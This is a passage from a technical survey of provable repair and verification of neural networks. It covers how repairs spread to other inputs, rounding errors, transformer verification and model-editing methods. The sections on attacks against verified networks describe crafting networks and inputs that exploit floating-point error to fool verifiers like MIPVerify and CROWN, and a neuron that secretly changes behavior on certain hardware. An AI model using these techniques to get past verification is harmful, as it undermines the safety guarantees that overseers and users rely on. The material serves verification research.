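Suppose a repair of the output layer must raise one score by c on an input x₁, whose last hidden layer has the values h(x₁). If we measure the weight change by its Euclidean length, the smallest repair moves the score on any other input x by

c × (h(x) · h(x₁)) / (h(x₁) · h(x₁)).

Let h(x₁) be (3, 4) and c be 1. The repair adds 0.12 and 0.16 to the two weights. This raises the same score by 0.84 for an input with hidden values (3, 3) and by 0.48 for one with (4, 0). The score stays the same only for inputs where both hidden neurons output zero.

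If the input with (3, 3) has the same fault as x₁, it receives most of the correction, but if it is a correctly classified image of something else, the same 0.84 may be enough to change its label. The formula depends only on how similar the hidden values are, not on whether the old output was right. This is why repairing 100 lines could correct thousands of other foggy digits and also damage clear ones.

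REASSURE avoids the damage but also loses the benefit of correcting similar inputs. Fu and Li treat its small change near the repaired digits as an advantage, but a neighboring image with the same fault needs a large change, which REASSURE rarely provided in Chi and colleagues' tests. The preferable behavior depends on the fault. A local patch is clearly better for a watermark, which is an isolated exception, while a correction that spreads is preferable for fog, which affects every image in a similar way.

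### Constraints that preserve behavior

The specification can include the behavior to preserve, so that preserving it doesn't depend on the change being small. For classification, one adds correctly classified inputs with their current labels. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair sets included some such inputs, and each of their lines from a clear image to a foggy one also specifies the clear image's label.

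A stricter version limits how far the outputs may move. In a decoupled network, a change Δ to one value layer moves the output at x by exactly J_xΔ, so the condition is

−ε ≤ J_xΔ ≤ ε

for every protected point x. This is linear, and the linear program can include it. To protect a whole polytope, one imposes the condition at the corners of every linear region inside it, as for region repair. The guarantee is then as strong as the guarantee of the correction itself, and just as limited by the number of regions.

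In the report's one-input network, preserving more of the original behavior requires a larger weight change. The repair that lowered one weight by 0.2 also moved the output at x = 2, outside the specified interval, from −1 to −0.6. If the output at x = 2 must stay at −1, the smallest L₁ repair of the decoupled network's first layer lowers the weight into h₂ by 0.2 and the weight into h₃ by 0.6, and raises the bias of h₃ by 0.8. These changes total 1.6, eight times the earlier change. Minimizing weight distance would therefore have favored the first repair, even though it does more damage outside the interval.

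If we require the output to stay at −1 from x = 1.6 to x = 2, no repair of this layer exists. The decoupled network's output is a straight line to the right of x = 1, so it would also be −1 at x = 1.5, which violates the specification. A repair exists if we let the output between x = 1.6 and x = 2 move by up to ε, and the smallest workable ε is about 0.13. The original repair moved the output there by up to 0.4.

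The output term in the objective used by Tao and colleagues favors small output changes but sets no limit on them. After a repair, a verifier can also check preservation by taking the old and new networks side by side and bounding the difference between their outputs. This works for any repair method that produces a network the verifier supports, but if the check fails, it does not provide a better repair.

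*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes how difficult it is in practice to avoid all regressions, which are inputs that the network got right before the repair and gets wrong afterward. When the repair had to avoid every regression on both the training and the test data, it corrected very few inputs, sometimes one and sometimes none. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged. Occluded objects were especially difficult because the size and position of the obstruction vary so much. The report calls for an optimization method that rules out regressions completely without restricting the search too much. Linear constraints can rule out regressions on every input in a list, but they can leave no possible repair, as the one-input network shows, and they guarantee nothing about inputs outside the list.

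### Repeated repairs

People usually find faults one at a time, so a network in use may need many repairs. Fu and Li warn of circular repair, in which a new repair undoes an earlier one.

The two-weight example shows how this happens. The first repair raised the score of the input with hidden values (3, 4) by 1. Suppose a second repair must lower the same score for the input with hidden values (3, 3) to 1 below its original value. The first repair had raised that score by 0.84, so it now has to fall by 1.84. The smallest change that does this lowers both weights by about 0.31, which leaves the first input's score 1.15 below its original value. Alternating between the two repairs does approach a solution, but each pair of repairs removes only 2 percent of the remaining distance. Solving for both requirements together gives weight changes of −2.33 and 2 in one step. This joint change is about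 15 times as long as the first repair's because the two inputs are very similar but need opposite corrections.

In practice, methods that change weights preserve earlier repairs by keeping every earlier specification and solving for all of them again. The linear program grows with each fault, and eventually there may be no repair of the chosen layer that satisfies them all. For REASSURE, Fu and Li prove that patching a new region does not make an earlier patched region incorrect. This result is a corollary of their theorem about side effects and has the same limits. A related problem occurs in large language models, which can lose earlier edits and other abilities after many edits.

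A safety proof may need repeated repair even when the network stays the same. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) considers controlled systems that meet new obstacles after deployment. Their safety is proved with a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. The method changes the certificate only near the new obstacle. On one benchmark, computing the original certificate took 617 seconds. Repairing and verifying it for a second obstacle took 13.5 seconds, while retraining the whole certificate did not succeed within two hours.

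For a third obstacle, the method could start from the certificate it had already repaired for the second. Repair can be impossible if the change is confined to too small a region. On the two benchmarks where the paper varied the size of the repair region, there was no repair at 60 percent of the default size, but at 80 and 100 percent the first stage of the method succeeded in 8 to 15 seconds.

### What accuracy leaves out

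Drawdown is a net figure, so newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. You et al. therefore measure backward compatibility, the probability that the repaired model is wrong on an input that the original got right. They give the example of a doctor who knows from experience where a diagnostic model is reliable and who, after an update, may still trust it in cases where it now fails.

If a is the original accuracy, B the share of right answers that the repair breaks and R the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then

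drawdown = aB − (1 − a)R.

Drawdown alone doesn't show how many right answers a repair broke. SqueezeNet's best drawdown of 1.1 points could come from a repair that broke 1.2 percent of the right answers and corrected none of the wrong ones, or from one that broke 4.6 percent of the right answers and corrected half of the wrong ones.

You and colleagues also evaluated fairness, and robustness to small changes in the input. None of their 16 methods corrected the most errors while also raising accuracy and preserving the other three properties. Methods that retrain the whole model did best on correctness. REASSURE and 3M-DNN, which as a group corrected the fewest errors, improved overall accuracy more than the methods that adjust selected neurons. One would expect this if REASSURE and 3M-DNN also broke fewer correct answers. All the methods became less effective as the models grew.

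The comparison responds to an interview study in which practitioners said they did not use such tools because they distrusted results from different and sometimes nonstandard experiments and feared side effects on other properties. Some earlier evaluations had used part of the test set for the repair itself, which You and colleagues criticize because it can leak data or encourage overfitting. Fu and Li's digit experiment also repaired test images, but in that case readers can at least subtract the effect.

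You et al. built a common platform and published their data, which makes it easier to compare new methods on equal terms. However, their study covers wrong predictions on individual inputs, not properties of whole regions. They found 36 methods but had to exclude 19 that they could not reproduce or adapt. The final 16 include neither decoupled repair nor APRNN, so the main evidence on the side effects of those two methods still comes from their developers and the developers of competing tools.

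## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves out

Even for inputs inside the specification, the guarantee may not hold for the program that runs on an aircraft or a phone. Most of these proofs are about a mathematical function that computes with real numbers, while the program uses numbers of limited precision and rounds after almost every step. The solvers and verifiers used to produce the proofs usually round as well.

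### A repair on the boundary

In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example of point repair, the one-input network must output at most −0.8 at x = 0.5. Only h₂ is active at that input, so the output is −0.5w, where w is the weight into h₂, and the constraint becomes w ≥ 1.6. The smallest repair raises w from 1 to exactly 1.6. Any linear program that minimizes the change likewise ends on the boundary of the allowed set, because a repair in the interior could be smaller and still satisfy the constraints.

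The number 1.6 has no finite binary expansion, so a computer stores a nearby number. In 16-bit floating point (half precision), the nearest one is 1.599609375. The output at x = 0.5 is then about −0.7998, which the specification forbids. In the 32-bit format, the nearest number is slightly above 1.6, and the same repair still satisfies the specification.

The solver can also return weights that slightly violate a constraint, because LP solvers treat a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below a tolerance, often around one in a million. With that tolerance, a solver may return w = 1.599998, which gives an output of −0.799999. Sotoudeh and Thakur's soundness theorem assumes that the solver satisfies every constraint exactly and is right when it reports that a layer has no repair.

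Storing weights in a coarse number format can erase a repair. If 8-bit integers represent weights between −2 and 2, neighboring values are about 0.016 apart. Goldberger and colleagues' modifications of an ACAS Xu network changed one or two weights by 0.002 or 0.003, so with this spacing each changed weight would usually round to the same value as before.

### Margins and a second verification

The usual remedy is to require slightly more than the specification does. If the output at x = 0.5 must be at most −0.801, w must be at least 1.602. Rounding w to the nearest 16-bit number, 1.6015625, gives an output of −0.8008, which still satisfies the original specification.

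Here we can calculate how large the margin must be, because rounding moves w by less than 0.0005 and the output by half as much. In a deep network, thousands of rounded weights and sums act together, so one chooses a margin, repairs the network, rounds its weights and runs a verifier on the result. If the verifier finds a counterexample, one tries again with a larger margin. The guarantee comes from the final verification, and the margin only makes the rounded network more likely to pass it.

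Sometimes there is no room for a margin. To keep the same network's output between −0.8 and −0.4 for x from 0.5 to 1.5, the region repair must set w to exactly 0.8. This repair exists in the real numbers, but no binary format of any length can store it, because 0.8 has no finite binary expansion either. If the repair may also change the bias of h₂, setting w to 0.6 and the bias to 0.15 keeps the output between −0.75 and −0.45. That leaves a margin of 0.05 on both sides but increases the total change from 0.2 to 0.55.

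Weights can also change after deployment because of radiation, deliberate attacks on memory, or imprecise analog hardware. Wurm studies the case where each weight may take any value in a given range. Deciding whether a ReLU network stays safe for every combination of weights in these ranges is complete for ∀ℝ, the counterpart of ∃ℝ that uses "for all" instead of "there exists". The parameter ranges in *Provably Safe Model Updates* give a sufficient test. They would also cover rounding of the weights, but not rounding of the sums.

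### Attacks on verified networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. They targeted MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming that in theory always gives the right answer. They trained one small classifier on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR10 photographs.

For each image, they searched for a factor by which to multiply all the pixels so that MIPVerify could only just verify the classifier as robust. They then used the verifier to find the image in the permitted neighborhood where the correct label had the smallest lead. Finally, they added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of pixels and kept those that reduced the lead, until the running network gave a wrong label.

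The experiment covered 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing the convolutional layers, 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, the search found a misclassified image inside a neighborhood that MIPVerify had certified as safe. The fastest convolution method, which also has the largest rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. In 18 cases, the network already misclassified the image that the verifier returned, so no random changes were needed.

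Few ordinary images lie this close to the boundary, so Jia and Rinard had to search for them. A minimal repair, however, creates the conditions the attack needs, because it puts the network's output on the boundary at one or more of the listed points.

Rounding errors can also affect outputs for inputs between the corners. Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by up to a millionth and saw the outputs fluctuate irregularly, although no ReLU switched on or off. A network computed with rounding is therefore not exactly affine on a linear region, so correct outputs at the corners no longer prove that every output between them is correct.

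Jia and Rinard reject verifying a slightly larger neighborhood to claim robustness for the smaller one, because the verifier itself rounds and nobody has proved how large its error can be. MIPVerify had already returned "not a number" on some networks that other researchers had pruned. Adding a margin and then verifying therefore restores the guarantee only if the verifier accounts for rounding in its own calculations and in the deployed network.

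Looser bounds make a verifier less likely to miss rounding errors by accident, because the slack acts as an unintended safety margin. CROWN, which uses bound propagation, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones that MIPVerify accepted. But an attacker who designs the network can remove that protection. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that comes as close as possible to turning on but never does in exact arithmetic. The label depends on whether this neuron's output is larger than a score fixed at 0.0000001. CROWN verified the network as robust, yet rounding errors changed the label with all five convolution methods.

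In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also designed networks to mislead a verifier. They exploited rounding to make a network's actual robustness differ from what the verifier computed. Both attacks matter to anyone who repairs a network from an untrusted supplier.

### One network on different hardware

A verifier can round all its bounds outward so that they contain the exact result, but they may still not contain what the network computes when it runs. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterward gives 0, while subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Software libraries and processors add long sums in different orders, so a neuron with these three terms could be inactive on one machine and active on another.

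A malicious designer could use such a neuron to secretly change the network's behavior only on certain hardware. A verifier that does the subtraction first gets exactly 1, with no rounding error. Jia and Rinard suggest specifying which implementations a sound verifier's results apply to.

They also describe a way to remove the discrepancy. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. Rounding to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ then recovers the exact result, as long as the accumulated error is less than half of s₀s₁. When s₀ and s₁ are both 1/16, this removes errors of up to about 0.0019. The verifier and all the implementations then agree, but the repair has to use weights that are multiples of s₁.

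### The complexity of verification in finite arithmetic

In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) studied whether finite arithmetic makes verification harder. They distinguish linear specifications from bit-vector specifications, which can constrain individual bits of the inputs and outputs. They also distinguish networks already in their final number format from networks with exact rational weights, where the problem includes a separate description of the format. The table gives the complexity of deciding whether a counterexample exists.

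| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Already in its final format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXPTIME includes every problem in PSPACE. It contains the problems whose yes-answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time, and these proofs can be exponentially long.

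For a network in its final number format, deciding whether a counterexample exists is easily shown to be in NP. A counterexample has a limited number of bits, so one can guess it, run the network in its own arithmetic and check the output. The problem is still NP-hard because the usual translation from logical formulas needs only the numbers 0, ½ and 1, which any useful format represents exactly.

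When the number format is specified separately from the network, counterexamples can be extremely long. A width of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits to write down, but each input then has a million bits. For fixed-point numbers, Alsmann and colleagues' algorithm reads all the inputs and outputs one bit at a time and stores little more than the carries, so it needs only polynomial memory. Floating-point numbers have to be shifted into alignment before they are added, which may require storing too many bits. If the exponent has a fixed length, the shifts are limited and the problem is again PSPACE-complete.

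*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved PSPACE-hardness and concluded that quantized networks are harder to verify than networks with real arithmetic. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute the increase in difficulty to the richer specifications. Their table suggests that the increase requires both a bit-vector specification and a separate format. A deployed network has a known format of perhaps 8, 16 or 32 bits, so NP-completeness is the relevant result for most repairs.

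They conclude that sound tools for such networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead. This is encouraging, but a complexity class is a poor guide to actual running times. Most fast verifiers depend on the network being affine on large regions, whereas a rounded network's output changes in tiny steps.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier is a large program and may contain bugs as well as rounding errors. A proof-producing verifier also outputs a proof of its answer. A much smaller program, the proof checker, checks this proof using exact rational arithmetic, so the user has to trust only the checker.

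Take the repair with w = 0.6 and a bias of 0.15, and the claim that the output y never falls below −0.8 for x from 0.5 to 1.5. On this interval h₁ is off and h₂ is on, so the proof has two cases:

- If h₃ is off, then x ≤ 1 and y = −0.6x − 0.15. Multiplying x ≤ 1 by 0.6 gives 0.6x ≤ 0.6, so y ≥ −0.75.
- If h₃ is on, then x ≥ 1 and y = 0.4x − 1.15. Multiplying x ≥ 1 by 0.4 gives 0.4x ≥ 0.4, so y ≥ −0.75.

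The verifier must find the cases and the multipliers 0.6 and 0.4. The checker only multiplies, adds and confirms that the cases cover the whole interval. The check still works if the multipliers are slightly wrong. If the verifier supplies 0.5999 instead of 0.6, a term of 0.0001x is left over. Since x is at most 1.5, the bound drops only to −0.75005. A margin in the repair allows for such losses. For large networks, the main obstacle is the length of the proof, because the number of cases can grow exponentially.

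A checker could also test the claim that no repair exists. Suppose the region repair may change only w and must leave a margin of 0.01. The constraints at x = 0.5 and x = 1 become w ≥ 0.82 and w ≤ 0.79, and adding them gives 0.82 ≤ 0.79. A list of multipliers for the constraints that produces such a contradiction proves that the linear program has no solution. Multipliers can also prove that no repair is smaller than a given size, so the claim that a repair is minimal need not depend on the solver's tolerance.

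A checker tests only the statement it receives. If that statement describes the weights before rounding, or assumes real arithmetic, a valid proof may not cover the running program.

### Ten slices of a five-dimensional box

Rounding matters only where an output is very close to the limit the specification sets. The choice of specification can leave much larger gaps. The proof for Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair of N₂,₉ for property 8 covers only ten flat slices of a five-dimensional box. These slices have no volume in five dimensions, so an encounter drawn at random from the box has zero probability of lying on one.

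The proof would cover very little of the box even if it also held for points near the slices. Suppose each slice is parallel to two sides of the box, and the proof extends to points up to 1 percent of the box's width away in each of the other three directions. Each slice then covers at most 0.02³, or 0.0008 percent, of the box, and all ten together cover at most 0.008 percent.

The 290 counterexamples outside the slices would have remained even if an exact solver had eliminated rounding error, and a proof checker would have correctly accepted the proof. An accurate description of the guarantee would specify the slices and the stored weights instead of saying that the network satisfies property 8.

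### The specification and its intent

The later repair by Tao and colleagues covers the whole box, but it guarantees only property 8. The system is meant to keep aircraft apart without needless maneuvers, while property 8 restricts one of its 45 networks in one kind of encounter. The property also refers to the five numbers that the network receives, so if a sensor reports the wrong bearing, the proof applies to the reported encounter and the advisory may be wrong for the real one.

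A specification can also forbid acceptable behavior, as property 2 apparently did. Provable repair is then worse than fine-tuning in one respect, because it enforces the wrong rule on every input in the region, while a fine-tuned network might follow the rule only in part.

Two simple checks can expose some of these problems before a repair begins. Engineers can look for a trivial network that meets the specification, such as one that always recommends weak left. If one exists, the specification needs further requirements. They can also test the specification on a trusted reference, which for ACAS Xu is the original lookup table. If the table violates a property in many states, engineers should review the property before repairing a network to satisfy it.

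## Large vision and language models

Many of the networks people now want to correct are transformers, the architecture behind language models and many image classifiers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words or patches of an image) and represents each token as a vector. The vectors pass through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

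Provable methods so far cover only a small part of what these models do. The usual way to correct a language model is model editing, which uses a formula to change some of its weights but provides no guarantees about its answers to new prompts.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Region repair needs a verifier, or bounds like those a verifier computes, so the limits of verification also limit repair. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on shared benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with a search that splits a problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. In the table, "solved" means α,β-CROWN proved the property or found a counterexample within the time limit.

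| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Verification tools have become much faster on ACAS Xu. Three tools solved all 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex had needed about eleven hours for property 8 alone.

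The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are large, but only five of their inputs vary. VGG16 is much larger, yet in some of its properties only one pixel varies. α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 robustness problems that the organizers chose to cover a wide range of difficulty, although those classifiers had undergone certified training, which is meant to make verification easier.

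The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify about 60 percent of CIFAR10 photographs correctly. The property to prove was that the classification stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255. The benchmark leaves out the easiest cases, so the score of 123 understates what the verifier can do on a random image. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, but the benchmark also leaves out almost every case with a known counterexample, so it would rarely expose a verifier that wrongly answered "safe".

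### Why attention is harder to bound than ReLU

A ReLU takes one number and has two linear pieces, so a verifier can treat it exactly by splitting the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case.

Attention combines several numbers at once. For token i, the layer computes a score for every token j by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the input, a query q and a key k. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values v:

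s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d,  a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σₘ exp(s_im),  o_i = Σⱼ a_ij v_j.

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The scores and the output both contain products of two varying quantities, and the softmax adds exponentials and a division. None of these operations is piecewise linear, so splitting the input region tightens the bounds but never makes them exact.

Simple bounds also don't account for the weights adding up to 1. Suppose there are two tokens, both scores lie between 0 and 1, and both values equal 1. The output is then always 1. But if each weight is bounded separately, it lies between 0.27 and 0.73, which gives an output range of 0.54 to 1.46. The next block would start from this range and widen it further.

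Transformers normally also rescale each vector by a quantity computed from the vector itself. The competition's benchmark instead uses a fixed rescaling, which is an affine function after training.

### What can be specified for a large model

The simplest specification is a finite list of inputs. Once a prompt or an image is fixed, every attention weight in the unmodified layers is fixed too, so no bounds are needed.

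A second option is a small ball or box around the vectors that represent the words of a prompt. This is the usual kind of region, but most points in it do not correspond to any word, and a synonym's vector may lie outside it. A proof for this region may therefore cover no rewordings of the prompt.

A third option is to write the specification for a small classifier attached to a large model. The safeNLP benchmark, one of the sets in VNN-COMP, does this for two tasks: recognizing when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and handling harmful medical advice. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons sorts the vectors into two classes. For each sentence in the positive class, the designers generated variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing. They took the smallest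 box containing all the variants' vectors and required the classifier to classify every point in it as positive.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the two leading tools solved all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. The classifiers tested would be natural candidates for region repair, since they have only about 4,000 parameters. But a repair would cover only the boxes of vectors that stand for the sentences. A new paraphrase can fall outside its box, and a box can contain vectors that no sentence produces.

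The requirement "the model never gives dangerous advice" is much harder to turn into an input set A and an output set B. A would have to contain every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and they are separate points that don't fill a polytope. B would have to contain every harmless reply, but whether a reply is harmless depends on its meaning and on who is asking, which linear inequalities on the model's scores can't express. The model also generates its reply one token at a time and takes each token back as input, so the same difficulties arise as with controllers.

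A second network could classify the replies, and B could be defined as the set of replies it accepts. The specification would then be exact, but a proof would show only that the second network accepts every reply. Harmful replies that this network wrongly accepts would still satisfy the specification.

### PRoViT: repairing the last layer of a vision transformer

Nawas, Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, use the first option, a finite list. Their method, PRoViT, corrects a classifier on a list of images by changing only its last layer. That layer computes one score per label from a vector v:

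y_l = w_l · v + b_l.

Only the output layer changes, so v is known for each image, and a linear program can find the smallest change to that layer, as in Goldberger and colleagues' output-layer repairs. For each image with correct label l, the program needs the inequality y_l > y_i for every other label i. The attention layers don't affect the difficulty, because the program uses only their final result.

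The remaining obstacle is size. The image collection ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and the largest model in the experiments, ViT-L/32, has about 306 million parameters and a last hidden vector of 1,024 numbers. The full program has 1,025,000 unknowns and 999 inequalities per image. PRoViT changes only the weights and biases of the labels that occur in the list. If K is the set of those labels, it requires for each image that

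- the new score of the right label exceed the new scores of all other labels in K, and
- the new score exceed the highest score that the original network gave to any label.

The second condition covers the labels outside K, whose scores stay the same. For 2,000 images with four different labels, this leaves 4,100 unknowns and reduces the number of inequalities from about two million to 8,000.

If the full program can repair every image on the list, so can the smaller one. Given any solution of the full program, we can restore the original weights of the labels outside K and add the same large number to the bias of every label in K. The comparisons within K do not change, and if the number is large enough, every label in K scores higher than every label outside K on all the listed images. The method is therefore complete for changes to the last layer, although Nawas and colleagues call it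 incomplete, presumably with changes to the whole network in mind. However, such a large bias would also make the network more likely to assign labels in K to unrelated photographs. Minimizing the change discourages this but does not rule it out.

On ViT-B/16, a smaller transformer, the full program took almost eight hours to correct 700 images and ran out of memory on larger lists. PRoViT took 261 seconds for the same 700 images, and the two repairs had nearly the same effect on other images.

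### What the repairs did to other images

The main experiment used photographs with artificial fog, frost, snow or excess brightness. The repair list had 500 images per label, all made from five original photographs by varying the weather, its severity and the rotation. Two further variants of PRoViT fine-tune the last layer. One does so until every listed image is correct, and the other does so briefly and then solves the linear program for the images that are still wrong. The table shows results for ViT-L/32, with drawdown on ordinary photographs and generalization on other weather-altered photographs with the same labels, both in percentage points.

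| Images | Method | Drawdown | Generalization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Linear program | 0.01 | 43.8 | 440 s |
| | Fine-tuning, last layer | 0.22 | 53.4 | 537 s |
| | Both | 0.08 | 49.1 | 541 s |
| | Fine-tuning, all layers | 76.80 | 24.7 | 8,502 s |
| 10,000 | Linear program | 0.02 | 31.7 | 3,095 s |
| | Fine-tuning, last layer | 3.24 | 36.2 | 3,960 s |
| | Both | 0.74 | 37.8 | 3,576 s |

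The linear program's drawdown is remarkably low, at 0.01 percentage points, or about five of the 50,000 test photographs. Fine-tuning all the layers ruined the classifier's accuracy, which had started at 77.0 percent, but that baseline is too easy to beat because the training set contained only four labels and nothing in the procedure described penalized forgetting the other 996.

The generalization figures also need caution. Every photograph in the generalization test has a label from K, so any repair that favors those labels scores well. The drawdown test contains all 1,000 labels but only ordinary photographs. Neither test measures whether a repaired network mistakes other foggy objects for traffic lights.

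With more labels, the linear program slows down and generalizes less. For 2,000 images with 400 different labels, it took 42 hours on a larger machine and gained 5.4 points on similar images, with a drawdown of 0.12. Fine-tuning the last layer took 53 seconds and gained 11.5 points, with a drawdown of 5.7.

The approach worked less well on convolutional networks. On 2,000 images, the linear program reduced ResNet152's accuracy by 11.3 points. VGG19's accuracy fell by only 1.0 point with the linear program but by 56.0 with fine-tuning. Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits vision transformers in particular, and leave explaining why to future work.

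The same techniques seem to perform less well when applied to an earlier part of a transformer. *RepTran* (2026) compares its search-based repair method with PRoViT's three variants, all changing the feed-forward network in the last block. On average, the linear-programming variant had a 22 percent higher rate of broken predictions than RepTran and took 90 percent longer. It also timed out on five of the nine benchmarks built on one of the datasets. The comparison does not test PRoViT as published, which changes only the last layer.

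### Repairing text classifiers

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs the second-to-last layer of a text classifier, which can have many more weights to adjust than the last layer. Text classifiers often have only two labels, so if the last hidden vector has 768 numbers, the last layer has 1,536 weights. The layer before it can have 768 × 768, or about 590,000.

An activation function now lies between the changed weights and the scores, so the scores are no longer linear in the change. WARP approximates them linearly, as gradient descent does, and solves a quadratic program that minimizes the squared size of the change, requires a margin on correctly classified examples, and penalizes any shortfall on the faulty ones. WARP then recomputes the approximation at the new weights and repeats until every faulty example has the required margin. Unlike decoupled repair, WARP keeps the original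 architecture and corrects the approximation error step by step.

On two language models that classify texts, WARP corrected every faulty example and preserved every protected one. On attacked texts outside the repair list, it was up to 18.8 percentage points more accurate than methods based on gradient descent. However, if the layer being repaired responds too weakly to changes in its weights, WARP first fine-tunes it together with the last layer. The protected answers are the ones the model gives after this step, so any answers that the fine-tuning broke are not counted as failures.

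WARP also gives each repaired text a radius within which the label cannot change. The radius is the example's margin divided by twice an upper bound on how fast the last two layers can change the scores. It applies to changes in the vector that enters the repaired layer, after all the attention layers, and not directly to changes in the text. To check whether a reworded sentence lies within the radius, one has to run it through the transformer, and one could then read off the classifier's answer instead.

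Tao and Thakur used PREPARED to edit BERT for local robustness, and ProGrad to edit Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Neither set of edits provides any guarantee about the text a model generates.

### ROME: changing one fact with a formula

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it completes a particular statement differently, for example by naming a different city as the location of a landmark. ROME (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second weight matrix W of a block's feed-forward network as a memory. The vector k that W multiplies is a key (unrelated to attention keys), and the output Wk is the value stored under it.

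To edit a fact, ROME first computes the key k* that the model produces at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several preceding texts. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. Finally, it looks for a change Δ to the matrix that stores v* under k* and disturbs other keys as little as possible. Let the columns of K be keys recorded while the model reads ordinary text, and let r = v* − Wk* be the required change in the output. The problem is

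minimize ‖ΔK‖² subject to Δk* = r,

where ‖ΔK‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the layer's output over all recorded keys. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a closed formula:

Δ = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*), with C = KKᵀ.

This is a rank-one change, which means that it can move the layer's output only along the single direction r. On any other key k, the output moves by

r × (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*).

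The same kind of formula described how an ordinary output-layer repair spreads to other inputs. The new factor C⁻¹ shifts the change toward directions in which the recorded keys have small components. For example, let the recorded keys be (2, 0) and (0, 1), and k* be (1, 1). Then C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and Δ = r × (0.2, 0.8). The output changes by 0.4r and 0.8r on the two recorded keys, for a total squared change of 0.8‖r‖². Splitting the change evenly between the two coordinates would give 1.25‖r‖².

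The formula does not keep any recorded output fixed. It also divides by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, so the weights change by a very large amount when this value is unusually small. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reported that a single ROME edit can ruin a language model.

ROME chose its layer by causal tracing, although Hase and colleagues later found that tracing hardly predicts which layer is best to edit.

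### MEMIT: many facts at once

MEMIT, from 2023, extends the idea to batches. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of all the new facts and the columns of R the required changes. MEMIT no longer demands that the new values be exact. It minimizes the sum of two errors, with a weight λ on the first:

λ‖ΔK‖² + ‖ΔK₁ − R‖².

The solution is Δ = R K₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹. In the example above, with λ = 1, this change reaches only 56 percent of the requested r. A smaller λ brings the new fact closer to its target but disturbs the recorded keys more. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers so that no single matrix changes much.

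As Nawas and colleagues note, ROME changes one fact at a time and MEMIT thousands, but both need each fact written as a subject, a relation and an object. A request such as "stop being rude" doesn't fit this form.

### AlphaEdit: leaving recorded keys alone

AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty on recorded keys with a condition that their outputs do not change at all:

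(W + Δ)K = WK, which is the same as ΔK = 0.

Each row of Δ must therefore be perpendicular to every recorded key. There may be 100,000 recorded keys, but one can check the condition on the much smaller square matrix C = KKᵀ. The sum of the squared entries of ΔK is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ, so ΔK = 0 exactly when ΔC = 0.

To satisfy the condition, one computes the eigenvectors of C. Those with eigenvalue zero are perpendicular to every recorded key, and together they span the null space. If the columns of U are these eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, the matrix P = UUᵀ projects any vector onto the null space. For any change Δ whatsoever, PK = 0, and so

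(W + ΔP)K = WK + ΔPK = WK.

AlphaEdit then chooses Δ to bring the new facts close to their required values, with penalties on the size of the change and on disturbing earlier edits.

Suppose the recorded keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Only the third coordinate lies in the null space, so every permitted change has the form u × (0, 0, 1) for some output vector u. For a new fact with key (1, 1, 1), setting u = r stores the value exactly and leaves both recorded outputs unchanged. A new fact with key (1, 1, 0) can't be edited, because its key is a linear combination of the recorded ones.

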